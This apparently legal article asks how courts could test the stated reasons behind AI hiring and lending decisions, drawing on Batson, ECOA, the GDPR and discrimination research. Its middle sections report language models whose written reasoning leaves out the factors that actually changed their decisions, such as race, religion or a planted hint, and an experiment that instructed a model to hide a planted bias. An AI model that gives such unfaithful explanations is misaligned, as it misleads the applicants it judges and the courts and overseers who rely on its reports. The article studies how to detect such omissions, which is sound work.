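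φᵢ = average over all orders of [score after replacing i − score just before replacing i].

On the scorecard, the order makes no difference. If the reference is the average applicant, her attributions are +9 for skills, +1 for experience, −4 for unbroken employment and −1 for college. They add up to +5 because attributions account for the difference between her score and the reference, and she scored above average. That would be an odd explanation of why the tool rejected her. If the reference is people who barely passed, the total is −9, which is closer to what she wants to know, but someone has to choose the reference.

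The method is more misleading when features interact. Suppose a different tool deducts 10 points from applicants who have both a break in employment and a degree from certain colleges, and deducts nothing for either alone. For an applicant with both, measured against one with neither, the Shapley values are −5 for the break and −5 for the college. The employer could report that the break lowered the applicant's score by five points, yet applicants from other colleges with an identical break lost nothing. If the listed colleges are historically Black, a judge would want to know above all that the tool penalizes a break only for their graduates, which the two values of −5 conceal.

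A counterfactual statement describes a change that would have reversed the decision. The software alters the applicant's details until the result flips, usually looking for the smallest change or one she could realistically make. If the scorecard gives four points for each year of experience, the employer could tell the challenger she would have passed with two more years' experience, which is more useful to her than a code. But she would also have passed if her college had been worth 18 points instead of 10, and an employer choosing between these two true statements will prefer the one about experience.

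Counterfactuals can also show that a stated reason was too weak to explain the result. Suppose that unbroken employment is worth at most 15 points. Without her two years out of work, the challenger would have gained seven points but still failed with 67, so the break counted against her but did not decide the result. This calculation is somewhat artificial, because working those two years would also have given her two more years' experience and a score of 75. Counterfactual software changes a model's inputs, and any claim about how her life might have gone requires further assumptions.

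If the tool is a language model, the employer may be able to produce its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. This might describe the challenger's skills as strong but raise doubts about whether they are up to date after two years away. Of the four kinds of explanation, it is the most like what a prosecutor would offer, and it would easily pass step two. The model writes one word or fragment at a time, each depending on the text before it, so the reasoning can affect the decision that follows. But the reasoning need not mention everything that affected the decision. The name of her college, for example, could make a recommendation less likely without appearing in the reasoning.

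An explanation that the employer requests after a complaint is even weaker, because the model writes a new text to fit a known result and could probably have defended the opposite result just as fluently. Experiments have found false reasons in both kinds of text, and anyone with a motive can make all four kinds of explanation look innocent.

### "The model predicts accurately"

The employer might reply that the tool accurately predicts who will do the job well, without saying anything about the challenger. This reason is neutral on its face because it does not mention race. It also sounds much more relevant than most of the reasons prosecutors have given, such as a juror's goatee, because predicting good work is obviously connected with hiring. In Eric Loomis's case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted accuracy as the reason for using sex as a factor in COMPAS.

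If judges accepted a claim of accuracy as a sufficient reason, nearly every challenge would end there, because most vendors can supply some figure for accuracy. More importantly, judges would have nothing to compare at step three. If a white applicant advanced despite a two-year break, that casts doubt on the break as a reason for rejecting someone else, but not on a claim about accuracy across thousands of decisions. A tool could be right about 90 per cent of applicants and still have rejected this one because of her race. Using race may even make a tool more accurate, if race is correlated with the outcome in the employer's records.

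Accuracy is a fair answer only when the tool predicts the outcome that matters and people have recorded that outcome without bias. *Beyond Intent* makes the point about outcomes for risk scores, which use arrest as a stand-in for crime. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a British medical school that, in the 1980s, selected applicants with a program based on its staff's earlier admissions decisions. The staff had been biased against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, and so was the program, which the British Medical Journal described as "merely reflecting that already in the system". The program may have predicted the staff's decisions very well, but the school presumably wanted to know who would become a good doctor.

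Biased records can undermine the reason given for an AI decision even when the employer has chosen a sensible outcome to predict. Suppose that half of an employer's Black workers and half of its white workers do the job well, but managers give poor ratings to one in five of the Black workers who do it well. The records will then show that 50 per cent of white workers and 40 per cent of Black workers are good at the job. A tool trained on these ratings will learn the false gap. If the vendor then tests the tool against more ratings by the same managers, the tool will look more accurate because it reproduces the gap.

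Lenders come closer to meeting both conditions. They care about repayment, and whether a borrower repays doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. But a lender sees repayments only from people it has approved, so its records may reveal little about groups to whom it seldom lent. An accurate prediction can also rest on proxies. In November the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records could act as proxies in lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An employer that cites a gap in employment as its reason may face the same objection.

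Accuracy is therefore a better reason for using a tool than for rejecting a particular person. A judge could give it some weight if the employer explained what the tool predicts and who recorded the outcomes, and gave separate accuracy figures for Black and white applicants. The employer should still have to identify what in the challenger's application lowered her score.

### What lenders must tell people they refuse

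The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires American lenders to do something like this. A refused borrower does not need a prima facie case, because the duty to give reasons applies even when nothing looks suspicious. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that gives specific reasons or tells the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

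The lender must give its principal reasons, and citing internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must also be accurate. Under the commentary, they must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit any principal reason. They need not make sense to the applicant. If a scoring system counted the age of her car against her, the lender must disclose that even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. *Purkett* also allows implausible reasons, but a lender that gives an inaccurate reason breaks the disclosure rule even if it had no discriminatory motive.

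In practice, the notices can contain little detail. The commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the CFPB provides a sample form with a checklist of items such as "Insufficient number of credit references provided". A lender does not have to tell an applicant how it treated others, so even an accurate notice does not let her compare her treatment with theirs.

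The rule was still in force in December 2026, although the bureau has withdrawn much of its advice on it. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists dozens of documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025. One, a 2022 circular, warned lenders not to use algorithms too complex for them to give accurate reasons for a refusal. Another, from 2023, warned them not to tick items on the sample form that did not reflect the actual reason. Lenders can no longer cite these documents as the bureau's view, but the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, which the withdrawal did not change. The bureau amended the regulation from 21 July 2026, but none of the three major changes described in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concerns the notices.

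Bank supervisors might not require banks to give clear reasons for AI decisions. The advocacy group Better Markets says new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ignores the risk of discrimination when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). By contrast, from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026).

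The challenger in the running example has no general federal right to be told why an employer rejected her job application. She would have had a right to reasons if a lender had denied her a loan.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law entitles people to more of an explanation, at least on paper. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit too low. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, and another court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the firm had to do.

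The Court answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The Court suggested it might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual statement. If the firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

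The ruling put the duty on the firm that had produced the assessment, which was better able to explain it than the phone company. But even that firm's explanation could be badly wrong. An Advocate General's opinion advising the CJEU recounts the Austrian court's concern that Dun & Bradstreet had shown the customer a particularly high credit rating. Its actual profile of her had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month.

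The GDPR right covers automated decisions, so an employer whose manager makes a real choice after seeing the tool's ranking can argue that the right does not apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is also meant to cover such cases. It requires the deployer to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (European Commission, *Article 86*). People are entitled to this explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system had legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The Act's high-risk uses include screening job applications and scoring credit.

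It is not entirely clear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The law firm Osborne Clarke's mark-up, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that Article 86 was not postponed, so formally the right already exists. But the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, so an employer could argue that no hiring tool counts as one yet.

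Under Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules begin only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could exempt a private employer from Article 86 for as long as it keeps using a tool sold in 2026 whose design never changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. For now, a rejected European applicant probably has a stronger claim under the GDPR and C-203/22, if no human had a real part in the decision.

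### Reasons that can be tested by running the tool again

Even an imperfect explanation from software may be better evidence than a prosecutor's, because a tester can rerun the decision with a changed application, and nobody has to judge whether the hiring manager looked sincere. If the employer blames the challenger's two years out of work, the tester can fill that gap, shorten an earlier job so that her total experience stays the same, and resubmit the application. On the scorecard she would still fail, with 67 points. If the tester instead changed only her college to one worth 18 points, she would pass.

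This is the best argument for bringing the *Batson* procedure to software, but it depends on the employer having kept the version of the tool that made the decision, the application as the tool received it, and the pass mark. If the tool ranks applicants against one another, the tester also needs the other applications. With a language model, the tester would again have to run each version of the application many times.

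Rerunning the tool can show that a reason is false only if the reason implies what would happen to an altered application. "Her score was too low", "employment history" and "the model predicts accurately" do not. If the employer instead says "Her two-year break lowered her score by seven points, and without it she would have scored 67", rerunning the tool without the break would test that in minutes. An AI version of step two should therefore require more than *Purkett* does. The employer should have to name the factors that mattered most, say how strongly each counted for or against the applicant, and give at least one change that would have reversed the decision.

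Requiring a specific reason would not shift the burden of persuasion to the employer, which was the majority's worry in *Purkett*, because the employer could still give an unconvincing reason as long as someone could test it. If the employer cannot give a testable reason, perhaps because the vendor refuses to help, it has not met its burden of production, and a judge could count that against it, as under *Johnson*.

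## Can outside testing show that a stated reason is false?

Outside testing can show that a stated reason is false or incomplete, and it can do so more cleanly than comparing jurors. The justices in *Miller-El* had to look for white jurors who resembled the struck Black jurors, but a tester can create an exact match by changing only the name on the rejected application.

She can also find out whether the tool holds the stated reason against everyone equally. Suppose that the hiring tool is a language model and that the employer blames the challenger's two years out of work. A tester submits four versions of her application, 100 times each, and the tool advances them this often (the figures are invented):

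| | With the two-year break | Without the break |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name | 60 | 70 |
| Black-sounding name | 30 | 68 |

The employer's reason is partly true, because the break lowers her chances under either name. But it lowers them by 38 percentage points under the Black-sounding name and only 10 under the white-sounding one, a difference too large to be luck. Justice Souter looked for the same pattern when he compared Black jurors with white jurors who had given similar answers. A tester who varied only the break, using the challenger's real name, would have confirmed the employer's explanation and missed the discrimination.

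### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

If the tool writes out its reasoning, a tester can check that reasoning too. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that makes one change to the prompt and compares the results. The new explanation fails if the decision changes and the explanation does not mention what was changed in the prompt.

Much of the early evidence came from experiments with planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes one in which researchers added a line such as "the answer is C" to a question. The models usually chose that answer, but their justifications almost never acknowledged the hint's influence. Newer models that reason at length before answering do somewhat better, though *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that they mention such hints less than 20 per cent of the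 time. Some researchers think these experiments exaggerate the problem, and a test question with a planted hint is very different from a job application.

The method also works on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd responses to ordinary prompts and tried to explain them by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses each time. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from the model Gemma-3-27B misstated what a short piece of code did. After the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters, only one of 30 responses made the mistake. A full investigation cost one or two dollars.

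The researchers also gave a second model three tools for reading the first model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would change the first model's behaviour. None of the tools improved on predictions made from the conversation alone. This is encouraging for a *Batson*-style procedure because it suggests that a challenger who can run experiments from outside may not lose much by lacking access to the model's internal activity.

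### Hiring prompts with realistic details

The clearest evidence about hiring comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks gave language models real résumés from the IT sector, with names changed to signal race and gender, and told the models in four ways not to discriminate. When the prompts were short and generic, these instructions nearly eliminated the gaps between groups.

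The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's or General Motors' careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The instructions against discrimination stayed in place, but interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Meta's page contained language about diversity, which might have explained why the gaps favoured these groups, but the gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted that language.

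Asking the models to reason before answering did not reliably remove racial gaps. With Meta's details in the prompt and only a yes-or-no answer allowed, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points, which disappeared when the models had to reason first. Racial gaps returned when the researchers added the top-10-per-cent rule. For that test they used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly every candidate. A vendor's test that finds no bias may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves under a particular employer's instructions.

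Karvonen and Marks also found racial bias when résumés carried no names. In this experiment, they added a line to anonymised résumés about membership of a college's alumni network. They compared two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white, of broadly similar standing and in the same two cities. The open models they tested favoured candidates linked to the Black colleges, in some cases by several points. This comparison is less exact than a change of name, because colleges signal other things besides race. The researchers' best evidence that race was responsible came from a test that an outsider could not have run. They neutralised a pattern inside the models that tracked race, which they had identified from unrelated examples, and the gap shrank to below 2.5 points.

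The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the models' written explanations, even where decisions differed by those traits. They searched the explanations for keywords and also had GPT-4o read them. They then looked closely at the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason before answering, changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. None of those explanations mentioned race or gender either. An employer that offered this reasoning at step two would have given a neutral, specific and plausible reason that omitted a factor that had changed the result.

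### Searching for factors that nobody has named

Karvonen and Marks knew which traits they wanted to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an automated search for any factor that changes a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. The paper calls such a factor an "unverbalized bias", but "unstated factor" is more neutral, since some may be harmless.

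Their definition has two parts. Take many applications and write two versions of each, one that strengthens the factor and one that weakens or removes it. Let D⁺ be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the first version, and D⁻ the number in which it accepts only the second. The factor is unstated if

1. D⁺ and D⁻ differ by more than chance would explain, and
2. the model cites the factor as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the D⁺ + D⁻ pairs in which its decision flipped.

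A citation in either explanation counts, but repeating a fact from the application counts only if the model uses it to justify the decision.

The search first sorts the applications into 10 groups of similar applications and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes factors that might sway a biased reader. It never sees the decisions of the model under test, so they cannot influence its proposals. Another model writes the paired versions, and a third discards any factor whose versions differ in some other important way. The model under test then decides the original applications, and the search drops any factor that this model cites in more than 30 per cent of its responses.

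The remaining factors go through several rounds of paired testing. The first round uses about 200 applications, and the number doubles each round. After each round, the program drops factors that the model cites too often when its decision flips, and factors that have almost no chance of becoming statistically significant. It uses McNemar's test, as in the earlier name-swap example, but with a much stricter threshold to account for the number of factors tried and the repeated checks.

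Arcuschin and colleagues ran this search on seven models and three tasks: choosing candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students to university. They found 52 unstated factors, counting overlapping versions of the same factor separately. In hiring, gender and race or ethnicity each affected five of the seven models. Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial effect favoured the minority group. The effects were small, averaging 3.4 percentage points. Some factors were less familiar. For example, two Gemma models approved more loans when the applicant wrote formally, but hardly ever gave this as a reason.

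In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio too high when it rejected him, and called the same ratio acceptable when it approved him.

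Another pair is even closer to *Miller-El*. A 55-year-old janitor in Ohio reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model refused the loan, with an explanation that described the income as "exceptionally high for a janitor" and raised the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan and described the same figure as a "strong income level". Suspicion about a janitor's income is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, and a judge who read only the refusal would probably accept it. The reason looks false only when the refusal is compared with the approval. Across the experiment, specifying a minority ethnicity raised approvals by 6 points, and the model's explanations cited ethnicity in 1.7 per cent of flips.

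To check that the search worked, the researchers planted biases in one of the Gemma models. They told the model to favour and then to disfavour each of 20 factors, sometimes openly and sometimes while hiding it. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85 per cent), always in the right direction, and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly. It missed the other six because it mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a mention of the hidden factor. This is good evidence that the method can catch a strong hidden preference, but weaker evidence about effects of three or four points, because the hidden instructions told the model always to approve one group and always to reject the other.

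### Nine mentions in ninety flips

In the invented test of 1,000 applications, changing the name flipped the tool's decision 90 times, 60 times against the Black-sounding name and 30 times in its favour. Suppose the tool's reasoning mentions race in nine of those 90 pairs. That is 10 per cent, well below the 30 per cent limit, and chance is unlikely to explain the imbalance, so race is an unstated factor under the definition.

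A tester who stopped there would exaggerate how much the tool leaves out, because language models often change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites research in which six models did so in 2.5 to 23.7 per cent of repeated runs. Some of the 90 flips are therefore probably random. If random flips go both ways equally often and a Black-sounding name never helps, then all 30 flips in favour of the Black-sounding name are random, and so are about 30 of the 60 against it. Race changed only the other 30 decisions. If all nine mentions of race fall among those 30, the tool cited race in 30 per cent of the decisions that race changed and left it out of the other 21, which only just satisfies the definition.

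The same correction applies to the published results, and it weakens some more than others. The size and significance of the religion effect imply roughly 350 flips, with about 90 more in one direction than the other. The model cited religion in about 43 of the flips. In the extreme case, where religion changed only those 90 decisions and all the citations fell among them, the model cited religion in nearly half of the decisions it changed. The result for ethnicity is much stronger. The surplus was also about 90, out of roughly 150 flips, but the model cited ethnicity in only two or three.

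Because some flips are random, there is only about an even chance that race made the difference for a challenger whose application was one of the 60. A court deciding whether the tool discriminated against her should therefore give more weight to repeated runs of her own application, as in the table at the start of this section, than to an average over other people's applications.

She also has an advantage over researchers who search for unknown factors. Because she suspects race before she starts, she runs only one test, and the invented p-value of 0.002 is convincing. Someone who had tested 80 factors, about as many as Arcuschin and colleagues tested on each model in hiring, would need a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 80, or about 0.0006, so 0.002 would be too high.

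Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as cited even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it, and that part of the definition would need to change before a court could use it. Grok 4.1 Fast, which mentioned race far more than the other models, sometimes described a loan applicant's background as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The researchers wanted to find factors that a reader of the reasoning would miss, and a reader would at least notice this one. But if a paired test shows that race changed the decision, the statement that race was irrelevant is false, and a judge looking for pretext should count it against the employer.

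### How an employer could attack the test

The employer would first challenge the altered application. Changing a name is easy, but many other changes alter more than the intended trait. When Arcuschin and colleagues tried to vary the prestige of a candidate's college, the software replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a two-year community college degree, which also changed the level of education. Their quality check discarded 235 of 556 proposed factors, mostly for problems of this kind. Even good variations can give unstable results. When the researchers had the software rewrite one set of gender variations three times, the measured effect on the same model was 2.0, 2.0 and then 0.2 points.

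A test's result can also depend on how it signals group identity. Young and Matthews describe an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group's identity changed the measured size of a bias and even its direction. An employer could therefore answer a test based on names with one based on stated race and get the opposite result. A challenger's evidence is strongest if she uses several names for each group and changes only details that her real application contained.

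Proxies cause a different problem, because a model may cite one openly without naming the trait behind it. Suppose the tool lists a white candidate's membership of a sailing club as a strength. An automated check for the word "race" would find nothing, and the stated reason would be true but incomplete. Removing names does not solve this. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that language models could still infer candidates' ethnic backgrounds from résumés stripped of identifying details. But the study also cautions that a model's ability to infer a trait does not show that the trait affected its decision. To show that it did, the challenger would have to test the effect of changing the proxy and then argue that the proxy stands for the trait.

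Finally, the employer might say that the tool left out something harmless. No explanation lists every factor, and a lender may have a defensible interest in how carefully someone fills in a form. Arcuschin and colleagues say each result should be treated as a candidate for further investigation, "not as a finding of discrimination". This defence is weak when the omitted factor is race itself, and stronger when the factor only correlates with race or ethnicity. For example, one model, QwQ-32B, favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it. To check whether models favoured language skills in general, the researchers tested French, German and Mandarin on four other models. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. The researchers concluded that ethnicity was probably part of the explanation, but they used only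 200 résumés for each comparison, and none of the results would have passed their own stricter threshold.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and the direction of bias has changed before. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same name test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, selected candidates with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. The later models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. A challenger who used the 2023 result against a tool built on a 2026 model could therefore be wrong about both the direction and the size of the bias.

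Studies published in late 2026 mostly find no bias based on names. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), *Can AI Judge You?*, had four models assess 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job and found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or Indian caste. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no reliable differences in hiring, lending or medical triage. Young and Matthews compared the pain treatment that 17 models recommended for patients of different races and sexes. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. Recommendations varied far more between models than between patient groups. Models recommended the higher opioid dose for the same white male patient in 6 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

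These results make it less likely that a tool built on a recent model treats people differently because of their names, but they don't settle whether its explanations are accurate. Gao and colleagues allowed only a one-word answer, so there was no reasoning to check. Roy and colleagues examined the models' justifications and found that they often did not match the decisions. When Karvonen and Marks made prompts more realistic, models that had looked fair showed bias, so a clean result on one prompt doesn't rule out bias on another. A challenger would need to test the employer's own tool, with the instructions and model version that it used to reject her.

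### A false reason without a liar

If the challenger runs that test and the court accepts her method, what she has disproved depends on what the employer said. If the employer said that race played no part, the test shows that this was false. If it said that her two-year break lowered her score, that may still be true, and the test shows only that the employer left out something else that mattered. But an employer should have to name the most important factors at step two, so a judge could fairly treat a large omission as a failure to give the real reason.

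In a jury case, a judge who reached that point would be close to finding a violation, because a prosecutor presumably knows why he struck a juror. With a hiring tool, the model produces both the decision and the explanation, and a manager may just pass the explanation on, so it can be false without anyone having lied.

The experiment with planted biases shows why more outside testing would not reveal whether someone planned the discrimination. Arcuschin and colleagues told one model to discriminate and to conceal it, and their search flagged the bias. It also flagged biases in ordinary models that had received no such instruction. The researchers suggest that developers may have overcorrected when trying to prevent discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this. In both cases, an outside tester would see decisions that changed with a trait and explanations that did not mention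 it. The tester would need evidence of what people had told or trained the model to do to learn that someone had planned the discrimination in the first case.

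## Whose purpose would a court be ruling on?

When a prosecutor's stated reason for a strike proves false, the court questions the prosecutor's purpose. A hiring tool has a designer, a vendor and an employer that uses it, and perhaps none of them wanted to reject Black applicants. A judge applying *Batson* to the tool would have to attribute a purpose to one of them or to the software, or explain why nobody's purpose matters.

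### "Because of" and "in spite of"

The rule that equal protection forbids only purposeful discrimination is usually traced to *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a dispute over a police entrance exam. Recruits in Washington, D.C. had to pass Test 21, a test of verbal skill that the federal government gave to job applicants generally. Black applicants failed it disproportionately, and some sued. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected their constitutional claim. Justice White, who had also written *Swain*, observed that white applicants who failed the test could hardly complain of unequal treatment, and he did not see why Black applicants who failed it could. He also feared that a ban on unequal effects would threaten a range of tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden poorer people more. The unequal effect was some evidence of purpose, but the police department's efforts to recruit Black officers were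 evidence against it.

Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether knowingly causing an unequal effect counts as purpose. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every non-veteran, whatever their scores. Over 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men, largely because women had never faced the draft. Helen Feeney, who was repeatedly passed over in favour of veterans, argued that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions, and that anyone would have foreseen this one. The majority agreed that the lawmakers must have known the policy would disadvantage women, but ruled against her. It held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its adverse effects on a group.

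The majority conceded that such a predictable effect supports a strong inference that lawmakers wanted it. But the evidence showed that they had wanted to reward veterans, and the preference also disadvantaged about 1.9 million men, by Justice Stevens's count. Justice Marshall, dissenting, would have made the state prove that sex had played no part. He noted that most other states helped veterans in milder ways, such as adding points to their scores. A challenger could make the same argument against a vendor that had a fairer and equally accurate version of its tool and chose not to sell it.

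### Looking for someone with a purpose

A tool's designers make choices that could easily conceal a discriminatory purpose. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between the software that learns from past data and the software it produces, which scores applicants. Designers decide what outcome the learning software should predict, what information it receives and which past cases it learns from. A firm that wanted to avoid minority workers could hire only the least productive minority applicants for a while and then train a tool on their records. The tool would predict that minority workers do badly.

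Kleinberg and colleagues think such schemes are easier to expose than a manager's prejudice. A designer has to specify an outcome to predict, and a court can check the employer's reason for choosing it. If the employer says it chose punctuality because it values punctuality most, years of its records will show whether it ever paid much attention to punctuality. An outsider with the training data could also repeat the training and see whether the designer had passed over a more accurate tool.

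But the same bias can arise without anyone planning it. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by able women and hires only women who interview badly. Records of those women's work would understate how well women in general do the job, and a designer who never saw the interviews would not know this. *Beyond Intent* suggests that a court could infer motive if designers included a factor they knew would harm a racial group. Under *Feeney*, though, their knowledge would only be evidence of purpose.

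The vendor may know more than any one designer. It decides what to build and which version to sell, and it may see how the tool performs for many customers. It is also best able to correct the tool for everyone. But it has not rejected anybody, and its obvious purpose is to sell software. A company that supplies a general-purpose language model is even further removed from the decision, because it may not know that an employer is using the model to screen applicants.

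The deployer is the closest equivalent of the prosecutor, since it made the decision and has to explain it. An employer that lets a tool choose its staff should arguably answer for the tool's choices as it would for a recruiter's. However, a court can attribute a recruiter's reason for marking down Black applicants to the firm, and if the tool has no reasons of its own, the court has nothing to attribute. The employer may even have bought the tool to reduce bias, and a finding that the employer meant to discriminate would then be false.

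The definition of discriminatory purpose in *Feeney* covers a decision-maker who "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action, so an employer that keeps using a tool for six months after receiving a report of a disparity has arguably reaffirmed it. But the employer may have done so in spite of the disparity, which would not show a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court later held that Georgia lawmakers had not shown such a purpose by keeping the state's death penalty in force despite evidence of racial disparities.

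Much depends on what the report contained. If it gave only the selection rates of 20 and 12 per cent, the employer can say that it kept the tool because the tool finds good workers, and under *Feeney* that is probably enough. If it contained a paired test showing that the tool rejects some people because of their names, the employer knows that it is turning people away because of race. It may regret this and keep the tool only to save money, but a commercial motive is no excuse. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, an employer may not refuse to hire women because its customers prefer men.

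Of these parties, an employer that ignores a sound paired test showing bias is therefore the most likely to have a purpose that a court would recognise. This does little to help the first challenger, whom the employer rejected before it knew of the bias. Inferring purpose from ignored test results would also give employers a reason not to test their tools.

That leaves the model's own purpose. Language models have made decisions that changed with a person's race while their explanations cited other reasons. If a prosecutor did the same with jurors, a judge would call his reasons a pretext. The law professor Charles Sullivan imagined an employer who tells a computer called Arti only to "Pick good employees," and Arti starts choosing by race or sex. Unless Arti's purpose counts, nobody has purposefully discriminated, even though the applicants fare exactly as they would with a bigoted manager.

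*Race-Aware Algorithms* recounts the thought experiment but objects that it encourages a false picture of software, because people make choices at every stage of building a model. That objection is weaker now that an employer can type something close to Arti's instruction into a general-purpose language model. The article argues more convincingly that computers do not act with intent in any sense that matters to discrimination law. A judge could infer the model's purpose only from how its decisions changed, and the court already has that evidence. Calling the changes purposeful would add nothing to the evidence, and the employer would still have to provide the remedy.

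### When the decision turns on race

A court could avoid deciding whose purpose matters by asking whether race decided the outcome. *Feeney* lends some support to this approach, because the U.S. Supreme Court wrote there that a racial classification is presumptively invalid "regardless of purported motivation", and it drew the line between "because of" and "in spite of" for laws that are neutral on their face. Kleinberg and colleagues give a parallel from employment. Suppose sound statistics show that, among workers over 50, a larger share of women than of men quit within a decade. An employer that marks women down for this commits disparate treatment, even if it has nothing against women. Purpose in such a case means only that sex was a reason for the decision.

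A hiring tool that lowers people's scores because their names predict poor ratings does much the same thing as that employer. Justice White's argument in *Davis* does not protect it, because white applicants who failed Test 21 were in the same position as Black applicants who failed it, whereas here the same application scores higher under a white-sounding name. On this view, a sound paired test on the challenger's own application would settle step three, and the employer would be liable because it acted on the tool's score. Title VII forbids refusing to hire someone "because of such individual's race", which does not require hostility.

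An employer would reply that in the earlier cases a person had adopted a rule that used race or sex, while nobody told this tool to consider either. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) reports that most scholars think American developers can avoid disparate treatment by leaving protected traits out of a model's inputs, unless they chose the other inputs to do harm. That makes sense for a scorecard with four headings, but less so for a language model that reads the whole application, because the name at the top is a signal of race. An employer that leaves the name in, when it could easily take it out, has a weak argument that race was never an input. A court would have to extend the earlier cases only slightly to call this a racial classification.

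### Where proxies fit

If the employer removes the names, the tool can pick up race only through proxies such as colleges and postcodes. In Britain and the European Union, using a proxy can be direct discrimination even if no one intended to discriminate. Weerts and colleagues explain that courts there treat a criterion as inherently discriminatory if it is inextricably linked to a protected trait. In *Dekker*, for example, the CJEU regarded a decision based on pregnancy as one based on sex. European law allows very few justifications for direct discrimination, so an employer could rarely defend the criterion by showing that it was useful.

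To apply this idea to software, Weerts and colleagues separate a feature's capacity to act as a proxy for a trait from a model's use of it as one. Proxy capacity is how well someone could work out the trait from the feature. Proxy use means the feature actually affects the model's decisions, to the disadvantage of people with the trait. Photographs of faces have proxy capacity because they usually reveal skin colour, but a system trained on them need not use skin colour against anyone.

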